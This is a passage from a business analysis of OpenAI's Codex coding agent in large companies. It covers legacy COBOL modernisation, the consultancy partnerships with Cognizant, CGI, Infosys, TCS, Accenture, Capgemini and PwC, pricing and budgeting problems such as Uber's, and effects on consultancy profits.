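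In late 2026, a company could keep its repositories, test systems and most of its data on its own infrastructure while OpenAI ran the harness and the model. This option was in public beta for companies building their own agents. The ready-made Codex Cloud still ran on computers managed by OpenAI. A bank that forbids customer data from leaving its systems may find it most practical to keep that data out of the agent's workspace and give the agent invented records instead.

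### Why old software is harder to change

Many large companies want Codex for legacy modernisation, which means rewriting or replacing old software that they still depend on. People who want a new program can usually explain what it should do, but when a program is 40 years old, the original programmers may have retired and the manual may be wrong, so the code may be the only complete account of the rules. Other systems may also rely on its oddities.

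Take a fictional electricity company with an old COBOL program that adds a late fee to overdue bills. The written rule is a fee of 1.5% of the balance. Codex turns this rule into a short Java program with its own tests, and all of them pass. Then the team runs both programs on the same accounts:

| Balance owed | Exact 1.5% | Old program's fee | New program's fee |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| £20.00 | 30p | 30p | 30p |
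| £45.50 | 68.25p | 68p | 68p |
| £12.50 | 18.75p | 18p | 19p |
| £10.00 in credit | −15p | 15p | −15p |

The third row differs because the old program drops fractions of a penny and the new one rounds to the nearest penny. If the company charges two million late fees a month and about half of them differ by a penny, customers will pay roughly £10,000 a month more, even though nobody decided to raise the fee.

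The last customer's payment arrived just after the company drew up its list of overdue accounts. The old program charges this customer 15p because its fee field has no room for a minus sign, while the new program would pay the customer 15p. Both are wrong, since the right fee is presumably zero.

The team should record the old program's behaviour before asking for a new one. It can take several thousand past accounts, remove the names, run them through the old program and save the results. These become characterisation tests, which check that a new program does what the old one did. Such tests were a mistake in the earlier bank example because the team wanted to know whether the program followed the rules. Here the team first wants to know whether the rewrite has changed anything.

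Someone in the billing department still has to decide whether the 15p charge should apply. If it shouldn't, the team can correct the old program first and record its results again. The rewrite then has to match those results, so nobody has to guess whether a difference is a repair or a new fault.

The team then moves the code one small part at a time. Codex can read the COBOL, explain it, propose a plan and write the replacement for one calculation. The team runs the saved cases, investigates every difference, and only then goes on to the next part. If the old program runs only on a mainframe that Codex can't reach, the team can give Codex the saved inputs and results.

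The team also has to compare the files that the two programs produce, not just the fees. Suppose the accounting system reads each fee from characters 41 to 49 of a line. If the new program calculates every fee correctly but writes it two characters further along, the accounts could still be wrong. Finding the systems that read these files may mean searching other departments' code and talking to the people who run the overnight jobs. A consultancy already working inside the company may be well placed to do this.

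Finally, the company can run both programs side by side, using only the old one's results, and switch to the new one once their results match. How long this takes depends on the business as well as the code. Accounts recorded in June won't show what the old program does at the end of the financial year, so the team has to create those cases itself or keep the old program running until then.

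## What the seven consultancies agreed to do

In April, all seven firms agreed to use Codex in their own work and deploy it for clients. The differences between the firms are harder to identify. Cognizant and CGI announced their partnerships on 21 April and Infosys did so a day later, but all three releases contain the same quotation from Denise Dresser, apart from the firm's name. According to each release, the consultancy's expertise helps companies use Codex to modernise old code, automate code review, find security flaws and build applications. TCS issued no press release about Codex that month.

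The firms also tend to describe plans and current work in the same confident tone, so the tense of the verbs matters.

### Cognizant

Cognizant planned to make Codex a standard tool in its Software Engineering Group, where engineers would use it to write, tidy, test and document code. The company gave no deadline or number of engineers. It said its engineers were already using Codex on clients' projects, including building machine-learning models and modernising old systems, but it named no clients and published no measurements.

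In July, Cognizant (2026) announced a security programme with OpenAI. AI can now find possible security flaws in large codebases quickly, but someone still has to check which ones are real, write a fix, test it and install it before an attacker gets in. Cognizant offered its 5,000 security staff for this later work.

Cognizant made a much larger commitment on 30 October, when it formed a group of more than 25,000 people to deliver Codex, ChatGPT and other OpenAI products to clients. According to Rediff's *Cognizant Forms OpenAI Frontier Capability Group With 25,000 Professionals* (2026), more than 21,000 employees had already earned over 40,000 OpenAI badges. Employees earned the badges by completing learning tracks, according to EconoTimes' *Cognizant Organizes OpenAI Delivery Group of More Than 25,000 Professionals* (2026), so the badges are evidence of training, not of experience on client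 projects.

Cognizant also cited modernisation work for more than 500 clients, but it's unclear how many of those projects used Codex. One client example was an assistant that combines search, writing, translation and approvals for an unnamed drug company. EconoTimes noted that Cognizant gave no usage or performance figures for it. The internal use that Cognizant described in October was in sales and customer support, which doesn't show whether its software engineers had made Codex standard.

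Cognizant has also been building Anthropic's Claude into the same kind of work. In late 2025, Anthropic said it was making Claude available to up to 350,000 Cognizant employees. By July 2026, more than 30,000 had completed Claude training, and Cognizant had added Claude Code to Flowsource, its software engineering platform (Cognizant, 2026). Flowsource gives agents specifications and coding standards, then checks their output against them.

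On 10 November, eleven days after launching the OpenAI group, Cognizant announced a Claude group that also had more than 25,000 people. EconoTimes' *Cognizant Forms Claude Frontier Capability Group of More Than 25,000* (2026) reports that Cognizant by then counted over 44,000 employees with Claude training or certification. Cognizant also offered to run clients' Claude systems, with access to Claude included. A third group, for Google's Gemini models, was backed by more than 18,000 people. If nobody belongs to more than one group, the three contain about a fifth of Cognizant's workforce.

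Cognizant also works with Cognition, which makes a rival coding agent. In September, Cognizant (2026) reported that the two companies' work at Odyssey Logistics had produced a net cost saving of 37%. The release named the client and gave a figure, which is more detail than Cognizant provided about Codex in April.

### CGI

CGI's agreement gives it early access to OpenAI's newest capabilities, including new releases of Codex. This could help clients, since CGI's engineers can find out what a new version breaks before a client depends on it.

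CGI (2026) said that "tens of thousands" of its 94,000 employees already used OpenAI's technology. That figure isn't limited to Codex users, so it might include employees who only used ChatGPT. CGI first used Codex in software engineering, then extended it to other roles. It was also working with OpenAI for clients in government, public safety and commercial industries, though it named none of them.

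CGI planned to run more training camps and innovation programmes for its own teams and to expand its existing joint selling with OpenAI. For example, CGI might introduce OpenAI to a city government it has worked with for years, or OpenAI's sales staff might recommend CGI to a bank that needs help. CGI didn't describe the partnership as exclusive and mentioned no agreements with OpenAI's rivals.

### Infosys

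Infosys announced on 22 April that it would combine Codex with Topaz Fabric, its "composable and open agentic services suite" (Infosys, 2026). Topaz Fabric seems to be a set of AI agents and related services that Infosys can assemble differently for each client. Infosys also planned to use Codex with its automated workflows and its controls on what agents may do. In a project for an online shop, for example, Codex might rewrite the checkout page while an Infosys agent prepares the new version for release.

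The collaboration would start with software engineering, old systems, e-commerce and DevOps (testing, releasing and running software). The announcement was almost entirely about what the collaboration would do or was "designed to" do. Infosys didn't name any clients or say how many of its 325,000 employees would take part. It also didn't describe any current use of Codex by its own staff, although OpenAI had said all seven firms were using Codex internally.

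Infosys refers to its "poly-AI architecture", which apparently means that its systems can use AI models from several suppliers. Anthropic was already one of them. On 17 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Infosys would combine Claude and Claude Code with Topaz, a wider range of AI services than Topaz Fabric. Like the OpenAI agreement, this one covered software development and old systems, and it also included agents for telecoms, finance and manufacturing. CIOL reported that the work would begin in a dedicated telecoms centre. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Infosys developers were already using Claude Code, so at that point there was more public evidence of Infosys using Claude Code than Codex.

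### Tata Consultancy Services

TCS's main agreement with OpenAI came two months before the Codex partnerships and was much broader. On 19 February, Tata Group (2026) announced that several thousand employees across its companies would get ChatGPT Enterprise and that TCS would use Codex for software engineering. TCS and OpenAI would also work together to build AI agents for particular industries and sell to companies in India and abroad.

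The agreement also covers data centres. HyperVault, a TCS unit set up in 2025, will develop AI infrastructure in India with OpenAI, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity. The industry usually describes the size of an AI data centre by its electrical power. The companies have an option to expand to one gigawatt, ten times as much. So TCS, unlike an ordinary consultancy, could probably profit from OpenAI's growth even if it never sold a Codex project.

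Under a separate, charitable part of the agreement, TCS and the OpenAI Foundation will offer AI training to young Indians and make technology toolkits for charities. They aim to improve the livelihoods of at least one million young people.

All of this was planned work. The February announcement gave no number of Codex users and named no client outside the Tata Group.

TCS then signed up with OpenAI's competitors. It announced a deeper partnership with Google Cloud on 24 April, three days after OpenAI named TCS as a Codex partner. On 28 May, it became the first global systems integrator for Mistral Forge, from the French AI company Mistral, and said it would create a dedicated centre and get early access to models (TCS, 2026). Companies use Forge to build AI models with their own data, according to Verdict. OpenAI doesn't offer this in a Codex Lab.

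In June, TCS agreed to give Claude to 50,000 of its own employees and build a dedicated practice around it. TCS also gets early access to Claude, according to Outlook Business' *TCS teams up with Anthropic, plans Claude access for 50,000 employees*. Anthropic (2026) said the work was "already underway", and some preparation may well have started, but its examples are better read as plans because they are all in the future tense. Diligenta, TCS's British life and pensions business, "will use" Claude to improve service for its 22 million policyholders, and TCS's banking software teams "will use" Claude Code.

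### Accenture

Accenture's staff were already using Codex in April, when Lan Guan said it cut weeks of work to hours. The company didn't say how many people used it. Guan mentioned prototypes, which are usually much quicker to build than software a client can rely on.

Many of those employees may have had another coding agent to choose from. In early December 2025, Accenture agreed to train IT workers on ChatGPT Enterprise. A week later it announced a similar deal with Anthropic, as BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) reported. About 30,000 employees would receive Claude training, and tens of thousands of developers would get Claude Code. Amodei called it Anthropic's largest deployment yet. So even if Codex saves weeks, Guan's statement doesn't show that it saves more time than Claude Code.

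Accenture also created a business group dedicated to Anthropic, with its own teams and sales plans. The two companies' first joint product is for chief information officers. According to Anthropic, it puts Claude Code "at the center" of software development and adds training, new ways of working and a method for measuring productivity gains. The firm measuring the gains from Claude Code would also be selling it, so clients have reason to be cautious about its results.

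### Capgemini

Capgemini has published more about OpenAI's Frontier platform than about Codex. Its *Closing the AI opportunity gap with OpenAI* describes how Capgemini's AI specialists work with OpenAI's forward deployed engineers to install Frontier. Capgemini contributes its knowledge of the client's industry, data and cloud systems, and handles the training and reorganisation that come with new software.

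Capgemini plans to develop products with OpenAI for retail and consumer goods, financial services, life sciences, and energy and utilities. Capgemini's page doesn't give the size of its Frontier practice or name a client. For Codex, the page refers readers to OpenAI's announcement and adds no commitment beyond the two jobs that all seven firms share.

OpenAI gave Capgemini an award for "Industry AI Delivery" at its 2026 partner summit. The award suggests OpenAI was pleased with Capgemini's work, but it is weak evidence that clients were, because Capgemini sells OpenAI's products. Capgemini has also invested in the OpenAI Deployment Company.

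Capgemini's page mentions no rival AI suppliers either. But Constellation Research's point about shared consulting partners presumably applies to Capgemini as well.

### PwC

PwC's most detailed work with OpenAI is in finance. In early May the two companies announced that they were building AI agents for planning, payments, tax, procurement and the monthly closing of the accounts. They were testing the first, a procurement agent, in OpenAI's finance department.

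PwC (2026) says the firm was building a procurement agent with OpenAI, and that the two companies planned to use what they learned for agents that do other finance work. If an OpenAI employee needed a new laptop, for example, the agent would ask about the employee's needs, answer questions about company policy, create a formal purchase request, and record the laptop's arrival. Finance staff would supervise the agent and remain responsible for the result.

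Codex has a supporting role. A finance employee who understands a process but isn't a programmer could use it to make a small tool, such as a dashboard that tracks spending or a program that finds payments missing from the accounts. This is an example of the wider use of Codex that Dresser talked about in April.

OpenAI (2026) said its finance team had used Codex to process five times as many contracts without adding staff. This is a large improvement if the quality stayed the same, but OpenAI didn't publish the number of contracts or an error rate. It also said its team had already achieved this gain and that the project with PwC would build on it, so PwC can't take much credit.

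PwC called the project the "first of its kind", although it had announced something similar with Anthropic ten weeks earlier, in February. PwC (2026) said it would help clients use Claude for "AI Native Finance", including forecasting a company's cash and modelling what might happen to its business, and would develop Claude tools for healthcare and drug companies.

Nine days after the OpenAI finance announcement, PwC expanded its work with Anthropic. PwC would give Claude Code and Claude Cowork to its American teams first and eventually to hundreds of thousands of employees worldwide. It would also certify 30,000 American employees on Claude and open a joint centre of excellence with Anthropic. Anthropic's *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology* (2026) calls this the deepest commitment in Anthropic's partner network.

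The expansion covers three kinds of work. PwC's engineers use Claude Code to build software for clients. Its deal teams use agents when a client buys a company, from investigating the target to combining the two businesses. The third kind is redesigning whole departments, such as human resources or supply chains.

PwC also created a business group called Office of the CFO (chief financial officer), built on Claude. The group sells finance work first to banks, insurers and healthcare companies. OpenAI had used the same phrase for its own project with PwC. While PwC was building a procurement agent in OpenAI's finance department, it was also helping Anthropic's finance department with controls and international payroll. PwC had tested Claude internally on accounting entries, explanations of differences between budgets and results, and responses to requests for proposals.

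Unlike most of the April announcements, this one included client projects that were already running:

- An insurer cut the time it takes to assess and price a policy from ten weeks to ten days.
- A project to modernise a mainframe was on time and under budget, even though it had four times as much COBOL code as planned.
- A stalled human-resources project had a prototype in a week and a full application in under two months. The application now handles thousands of transactions a day.
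- A cybersecurity team responded to incidents in minutes instead of hours.
- A professional sports organisation used agents in its management and in its online services for fans.

Anthropic named none of these clients. The mainframe project was unfinished, so it could still run late. Clients reported improvements in delivery of "up to 70%", which is the best result, not the typical one. That figure can't include the insurer's new process, which cut the time from ten weeks to ten days, a reduction of at least 80%. Presumably the 70% refers to how quickly PwC completes projects.

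Anthropic named one client, Advocate Health, an American health system with 167,000 staff, which was still "building toward" full deployment. Despite these gaps, PwC and Anthropic reported more results from Claude in May than PwC and OpenAI had reported from Codex.

PwC also kept its status with OpenAI, whose page about the firm lists it as an Advanced Partner and the winner of an award for "Trusted AI Innovation". On the same page, PwC describes itself as a launch partner for Codex.

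### Whether clients get neutral advice

The firms' commitments and their other suppliers compare as follows:

| Firm | Codex commitment | Stated scale | Other AI suppliers named in these agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizant | Make Codex standard in its Software Engineering Group | 25,000+ people for all OpenAI products | Anthropic, Google, Cognition |
| CGI | Train staff and sell jointly with OpenAI | "Tens of thousands" use OpenAI tools | None |
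| Infosys | Combine Codex with Topaz Fabric | None given | Anthropic |
| TCS | Use Codex for software engineering | None given for Codex | Anthropic, Google, Mistral |
| Accenture | Use Codex to build prototypes and client software | None given for Codex | Anthropic |
| Capgemini | The two common jobs | None given for Codex | None |
| PwC | Use Codex in finance as well as software | None given for Codex | Anthropic |

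This overlap can help clients. A manufacturer that wants to build a model from its own engineering records could ask TCS about Mistral Forge, while one that only wants better tests for its software could use Codex. A consultancy that sold only OpenAI's products would have a reason to recommend OpenAI to both manufacturers.

Having several suppliers also helps when one becomes unavailable. Anthropic reported that the US government had issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A client whose consultancy knew only Claude would have had trouble replacing them quickly. Cognizant now sells a product for companies that use several models, which Cognizant (2026) says helps them control the cost and quality of AI. The client may then depend on Cognizant's product instead, but changing models should be easier.

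In CRN Australia's *Cognizant to build 15,000-strong frontier AI workforce*, a Cognizant executive makes the case for the company's neutrality by saying its teams can work with "whatever cloud or model a client has already chosen". This is useful, but Cognizant may still favour a particular cloud or model when a client asks which one to choose.

Consultancies can favour a supplier without being secretly paid to. For example, a firm might have 1,000 engineers certified on Claude and 200 on Codex. A client's project would suit Codex slightly better, but all the Codex engineers are busy for six weeks, while a Claude team could start on Monday. The firm earns nothing from idle engineers, so it will be tempted to recommend whichever tool its available engineers know, in this case Claude.

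Joint selling gives consultancies a more direct reason to favor OpenAI. If OpenAI's sales staff introduce CGI to a bank and CGI then recommends Claude, OpenAI may send the next bank to another consultancy. Early access could have a similar effect, because a consultancy that gets new products before its competitors has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

None of the announcements includes a sales target for Codex, so outsiders can't tell how strong these pressures are. Cognizant and PwC as a whole seem unlikely to always favour OpenAI, given how much they have invested in Claude. But a client hires a team rather than the whole firm, so one that goes to Cognizant's OpenAI group will probably end up with OpenAI's products, even though the company has an equally large Claude group.

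Consultancies also have a bias toward recommending AI agents, which having more suppliers doesn't remove. A firm that has trained tens of thousands of people to install agents has little reason to tell a client that an ordinary program, or no new software, would do the job.

### What a client could ask

A client could first ask who brought the consultancy into the project and what the firm gains from each possible choice. The answer should cover commissions, discounts, free licences, investments and sales targets, including any that affect its advisers' pay, and is worth getting in writing. A firm may have good reasons to keep the exact terms private, but it should be able to say whether it has such arrangements.

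The client could then ask which supplier the firm recommended in its last ten similar projects. If it recommended Codex nine times, that could be favouritism, but perhaps eight of those clients already had contracts with OpenAI. The useful cases are those where the client had no previous commitment. The firm should also name the people who would do the work with each tool and say when they could start, which would reveal the staffing problem in the earlier example.

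The best evidence would probably come from a trial on the client's own code. For example, a retailer could take 20 changes its developers made last year and ask Codex and a rival agent to make them again, starting from the old code. Both agents would get the same instructions and permissions, and neither would have access to the original solutions. The retailer's reviewers would then judge the results without knowing which agent produced them.

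If the reviewers accept 15 of Codex's changes and 14 of the rival's, the difference could easily be luck, because there are only 20 tasks. A difference in review time would be more useful to the retailer. If each of Codex's changes takes 35 minutes to review and each of the rival's takes 20, then at 400 changes a month, choosing Codex would add 100 hours of review. The retailer would have to weigh this against the price of each agent and how well each works with its systems.

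The retailer should choose the tasks itself, because a consultancy that knows one agent better could pick tasks that favor that agent, perhaps without meaning to. Before the trial starts, the retailer should also ask the consultancy what result would change its recommendation. If no result would, the retailer can skip the trial and get advice from a firm that won't do the installation.

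## Who pays and who earns

A client that adopts Codex with a consultancy's help normally pays OpenAI for subscriptions and usage, and pays the consultancy for advice, engineering and training. On some projects the consultancy may run Codex on its own account and cover the cost from its fee, so OpenAI doesn't bill the client. A consultancy can also resell OpenAI's products, as PwC agreed to do with ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024.

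The consultancy may also earn money from OpenAI. Resellers usually buy at a discount and keep the difference, and software companies often pay partners a commission for bringing in customers. OpenAI hasn't disclosed such terms for any of the seven Codex partners. It later created a $150 million fund for partners, but a client can't work out from the fund's size what its own consultancy earns from a sale.

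If a consultancy earned a margin of 10% on Codex usage (an invented figure), a project with $30,000 of usage would bring it $3,000, a small sum next to consulting fees of several hundred thousand dollars. But if it sold Codex to a company with 5,000 developers who each used $150 a month, it would earn $900,000 a year for very little extra work. Clients therefore have most reason to ask about margins when a consultancy recommends a company-wide rollout.

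### What Codex costs a business

The simplest way to buy Codex for a team is ChatGPT Business, which includes it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview*, a Standard seat costs $25 a month, or $20 with annual billing. A Premium seat costs $125, or $100 with annual billing, and allows five times as much use. A company needs at least two seats and can buy credits for employees who reach their limits.

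Larger organisations negotiate an Enterprise contract. Some buy a shared pool of credits, while others pay in dollars for tokens, the small units of text that AI models read and write. These are OpenAI's standard dollar rates per million tokens for two current models, before any discount in the contract:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
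| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |

Cached input is text that the model has processed recently, so OpenAI can reuse some of the earlier work. Caching matters a lot for Codex because it resends much of the same text to the model on each pass through its loop.

A task that takes 100,000 tokens of new input, 1.5 million of cached input and 15,000 of output costs 50 cents with Sol and $2 with Astra, if the number of tokens stays the same. Fast mode doubles the Astra price to $4. Ultrafast, the quickest setting, currently triples it to $6, and from March 2027 will cost six times the standard rate, or $12. The same Codex task could then cost one developer 24 times as much as another.

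OpenAI estimates that a typical task with Sol uses between 2 and 15 credits. Judging by its credit and dollar rates, a credit is worth about four cents, so a typical task would cost 8 to 60 cents. OpenAI also says Codex costs an average of roughly $100 to $200 per developer per month, but warns that this varies significantly. Even at 60 cents a task, $100 a month would pay for about eight tasks every working day. The average presumably includes bigger tasks, more expensive models and agents that start automatically.

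### Why Uber's budget ran out

A company that buys 1,000 seats at $20 knows it will pay $20,000 a month. Coding agents are harder to budget for because, as PYMNTS pointed out, the cost rises with use. The ride-hailing company Uber became the best-known example of this problem in April, although its main coding agent was Anthropic's Claude Code, not Codex.

Uber encouraged its engineers to use AI as much as possible and ranked them by usage on internal leaderboards. A leaderboard like this rewards an engineer for running an agent five times when once would do. A few months into 2026, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the budget he had expected to need for the year was "blown away already".

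Uber later published a formula that calculates its spending by multiplying six terms: the number of people using agents, sessions per person, turns per session, requests per turn, tokens per request, and the price per token. A turn is one exchange between a person and the agent, during which the agent may send the model many requests. Because the terms multiply, modest forecasting errors compound quickly. If the token price stays the same but each of the other five terms is 25% higher than expected, the bill is about three times the budget. A finance department can count users fairly easily, but it has little basis for predicting how many requests an agent will make to fix bugs that haven't been found yet.

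Pauses between requests also affect the cost. Uber noticed that engineers often left a session idle for more than five minutes, by which time the cached text had expired. At OpenAI's Sol rates, sending 200,000 input tokens costs 2 cents if they are cached and 40 cents if they have to be sent again as new input. Uber extended the life of its cache to an hour.

Uber also sends small tasks to cheaper models, limits interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, and shows engineers the running cost of each session, according to *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026). With the same model, the cost of 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its April peak. Weekly requests had grown to 9.4 times their February level by August, but Uber said its total spending had been roughly stable since April.

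This is a real improvement, but Uber chose a flattering starting point. It had already spent the budget by April, and costs rose overall between February and August, according to the description of Uber's chart. Neppalli Naga also said Uber had achieved the improvement without restricting access (Rogelberg, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, 2026). Yet in June Uber had confirmed a limit of $1,500 per employee per month on each coding tool (Bloomberg, *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). The limit is at least seven times OpenAI's average for Codex, so most engineers probably never reach it, but it still restricts the heaviest users, who may account for a large part of the bill.

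Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that it was very hard to connect the growing use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said in an interview that Fortune (2026) quoted.

Meta and AT&T had also begun limiting employees' AI use by June, and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). Apple lowered its employees' AI spending cap in November (Tilo, 2026, *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap*).

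Waiting for token prices to fall may not reduce spending. Rogelberg cited a brief by the consultancy Bain, which found that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and 2025 while the number of tokens consumed grew by 450%. That implies spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

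Some Codex customers have no spending limit unless they set one. OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans* explains that an Enterprise workspace with a shared pool of credits has no limit on individual users by default. The setting for extra spending also defaults to "No limit", so work can continue after the pool runs out, and OpenAI may bill for it. An administrator can set the extra spending limit to zero, which blocks new requests but lets those in progress finish. In a Business workspace with no credits left, Codex stops for anyone who has reached their seat's limit, which could interrupt urgent work.

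### The two free months

On 13 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered two months of free Codex usage to companies that signed up within 30 days. He wanted to make Codex easier to try for businesses considering a switch, according to ProPakistani (2026). Less than an hour later, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% until 13 July.

OpenAI offered free Codex only to eligible enterprise accounts that contacted its sales team by 12 June, and only for users who were new to Codex. A company already paying for 200 developers would presumably have kept paying for them while another 300 tried Codex for free.

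For a company with 500 new users, the offer would be worth $100,000 to $200,000 at OpenAI's average cost per developer. If all 500 continued at the same rate, they would bring OpenAI $600,000 to $1.2 million a year. During the free months, OpenAI would pay for the computing and lose any income from companies that would have paid anyway.

The offer also made it harder for a customer to drop Codex afterwards. After two months, developers would be used to Codex, and would have written instruction files for it and connected it to their tools. Some of that work would carry over to another agent, but a manager who cancelled would still be taking away something people used every day. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts to usage-based pricing for Codex in ChatGPT business plans* describes OpenAI's April pricing as a similar bet on long-term lock-in.

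OpenAI announced that earlier change in *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026). Business and Enterprise customers could add Codex-only seats with no fixed fee and pay only for what they used. Business customers could also get up to $500 in promotional credit per workspace. The arrangement suited small trials, but on 24 June OpenAI stopped offering new Codex-only seats on Business plans.

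Free months are a poor guide to later bills if nobody tracks usage. Developers have no reason to choose a cheaper model when the expensive one is free, and automatic jobs set up in the first week may still be running when charges begin. A careful company would work out each week what its usage would have cost at normal rates.

OpenAI said in *The Codex enterprise promotion is now closed* that it had ended the promotion after "a month of strong demand". It didn't say how many companies took part or how many of them went on to pay.

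### How Codex changes a consultancy's profit

In a hypothetical project, a consultancy agrees to modernise a client's billing system, which would take 10,000 hours. It charges $60 an hour and its staff cost $40 an hour, so it expects a profit of $200,000. It then starts using Codex, which cuts the hours by 30% but adds $30,000 in usage charges for the consultancy to pay.

| | Hours | Client pays | Staff cost | Codex cost | Profit |
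|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without Codex | 10,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| With Codex, hourly billing | 7,000 | $420,000 | $280,000 | $30,000 | $110,000 |
| With Codex, fixed price | 7,000 | $600,000 | $280,000 | $30,000 | $290,000 |

Codex saves $120,000 in staff costs on the project and adds $30,000 in usage costs, for a net saving of $90,000. Who benefits depends on the contract. Under hourly billing, the client's bill falls by $180,000, twice the net saving, so the consultancy's profit falls by $90,000. Under a fixed price, the consultancy keeps the full $90,000.

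The $30,000 usage charge is based on heavy use. At 160 hours a month, 7,000 hours is about 44 months of work for one developer, so the charge comes to nearly $700 per developer per month. That is several times OpenAI's average but less than half of Uber's limit. At OpenAI's average rates, the charge would be under $9,000, and the consultancy's profit would be at least $21,000 higher in both cases with Codex.

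The fixed-price result probably won't last, because the client can bargain. Suppose a rival consultancy also uses Codex and offers to do the project for $540,000. If the first consultancy matches that price, its profit falls from $290,000 to $230,000. At $510,000 it makes $200,000, the same as without Codex, and the client gets the whole $90,000 saving. If the client persuades the consultancy that 30% fewer hours should mean a 30% lower price, the client pays $420,000 and the consultancy's profit is back to $110,000.

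Clients can use the consultancies' own claims to argue for lower prices. When Accenture says its staff now do in hours what used to take weeks, its clients may reasonably ask why the price is still the same.

A consultancy that bills by the hour can protect its profit by raising its rate. At about $73 an hour, 7,000 hours would bring in $510,000, which would preserve the original profit and still save the client 15%. But a purchasing department that compares suppliers by hourly rate may notice only that the rate has risen 21%.

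The example also assumes that the consultancy has other work for its staff in the 3,000 hours that Codex saves. If the firm pays them to sit idle, staff costs stay at $400,000. The hourly contract then loses $10,000, and the original fixed price yields a profit of $170,000, less than the firm made without Codex.

OpenAI earns more when a project uses more tokens, but a consultancy paid by the hour loses money by using Codex well, unless it raises its rate. A fixed price removes that problem, but it lets the consultancy increase its profit by reviewing Codex's changes less carefully. A client that agrees to a fixed price should therefore specify the tests and reviews it expects.

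### Whether AI shrinks the consultancies' market

Infosys shares had already fallen more than 22% in 2026 when the company announced its Codex partnership. The American Bazaar attributed the fall to weak forecasts, fears that AI would automate parts of traditional outsourcing, and economic turmoil from the war between the United States and Iran. AI services were still a small part of Infosys's business, bringing in 25 billion rupees (about $300 million) in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 5.5% of revenue.

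*Infosys Q2 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that AI services made up 10.5% of Infosys's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, up from 8.2% in the previous quarter. Salil Parekh, the chief executive, argued that large companies were now adopting AI at scale and that Infosys was its top clients' preferred firm to help them do it. Infosys also signed $5.2 billion of large contracts in the quarter, including one worth more than $2 billion.

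According to IANS's *Infosys posts flat PAT at Rs 7,823 crore* (2026), Infosys's total revenue rose 2.14% from the previous quarter, or by roughly 10 billion rupees, to about 492 billion. The percentages Parekh gave imply that AI revenue grew by about 12 billion, so all other revenue fell by about 2 billion, or 0.4%.

This is consistent with AI work replacing older work, but doesn't prove it. Infosys decides what counts as AI revenue, so if it adds Codex to an existing modernisation contract, it could start counting that income as AI revenue without gaining or losing any work. A change of 0.4% in one quarter could also have ordinary causes, such as a large project ending.

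*Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that Infosys lowered its forecast for revenue growth in the year to March 2027 from 1.5–3% to 1–2%, excluding changes in exchange rates. In rupees, revenue was 11% higher than a year earlier, but much of that increase probably came from currency movements. Profit rose by only 6.2%, so it was a slightly smaller share of revenue. Clients bargaining for some of the savings from AI could explain this, as could higher wages.

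Lower prices could bring consultancies new work, because clients could justify projects they previously couldn't. For example, a client that values a new billing system at $550,000 would refuse to pay $600,000 but would go ahead at $510,000, and the consultancy would earn $200,000 from a project that otherwise wouldn't exist. Large companies have a lot of old software they would like to replace, so there may be many such projects. They also need people to connect agents to their systems and control what the agents can do, which wasn't a business a few years ago.

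The amount of new work a consultancy needs depends on whether it wants to protect profits or jobs. If clients bargain the price of every project down to $510,000, the consultancy makes the same profit on each one as before. But each project needs only 7,000 hours, so the firm would need 43% more projects to keep everyone busy. If it billed by the hour at the old rate, it would need 82% more projects to maintain its profit. Infosys expects to grow by 1% or 2%, which it could comfortably do while employing fewer people.

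Consultancies have formed large teams around AI suppliers, such as Cognizant's groups of more than 25,000 people for OpenAI and for Anthropic. These teams could represent expansion, but a firm can also fill them by retraining staff whose old work is disappearing.

### What OpenAI earns

The Next Web reported that business customers accounted for more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue in April, and that the company was on course for an even split between businesses and consumers by the end of the year. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported that businesses already provided most of the revenue by the beginning of November.

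On 4 November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said annualized revenue had risen 70% in the third quarter and that the enterprise business had doubled. Annualized revenue is revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a full year, so it can rise much faster than the money a company has collected. Brockman didn't say how much of the growth came from Codex.

Revenue figures also depend on how a company counts sales through resellers. If a customer pays a reseller $100 and the reseller passes on $90, OpenAI's revenue from that sale looks 11% larger if OpenAI counts the whole $100 instead of the $90. Growth rates alone don't show whether OpenAI makes a profit.

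Large companies are attractive customers for OpenAI because their spending can grow without another sale. A company with 5,000 developers who each use $150 of Codex a month pays $9 million a year, as much as 37,500 people with $20 monthly subscriptions. If the developers start running agents overnight, the company pays more, while a subscriber's fee stays at $20 however much they like the product. A possible stock-market listing gives OpenAI another reason to want this kind of income. It confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June, and Brockman said in November that he thought the company could be ready to go public in 2027.

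Extra usage is less valuable to OpenAI than extra subscriptions would be to an ordinary software company, because every token costs money to produce. OpenAI has also been cutting its prices. At the Enterprise rate, a million output tokens cost $50 with GPT-6 Astra and $40 with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Meanwhile, customers are learning to economise. If Codex users cut the cost of each request by 34%, as Uber did with its own tools, OpenAI would have to sell about 50% more requests to earn the same amount.

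## OpenAI's deployment company and partner network

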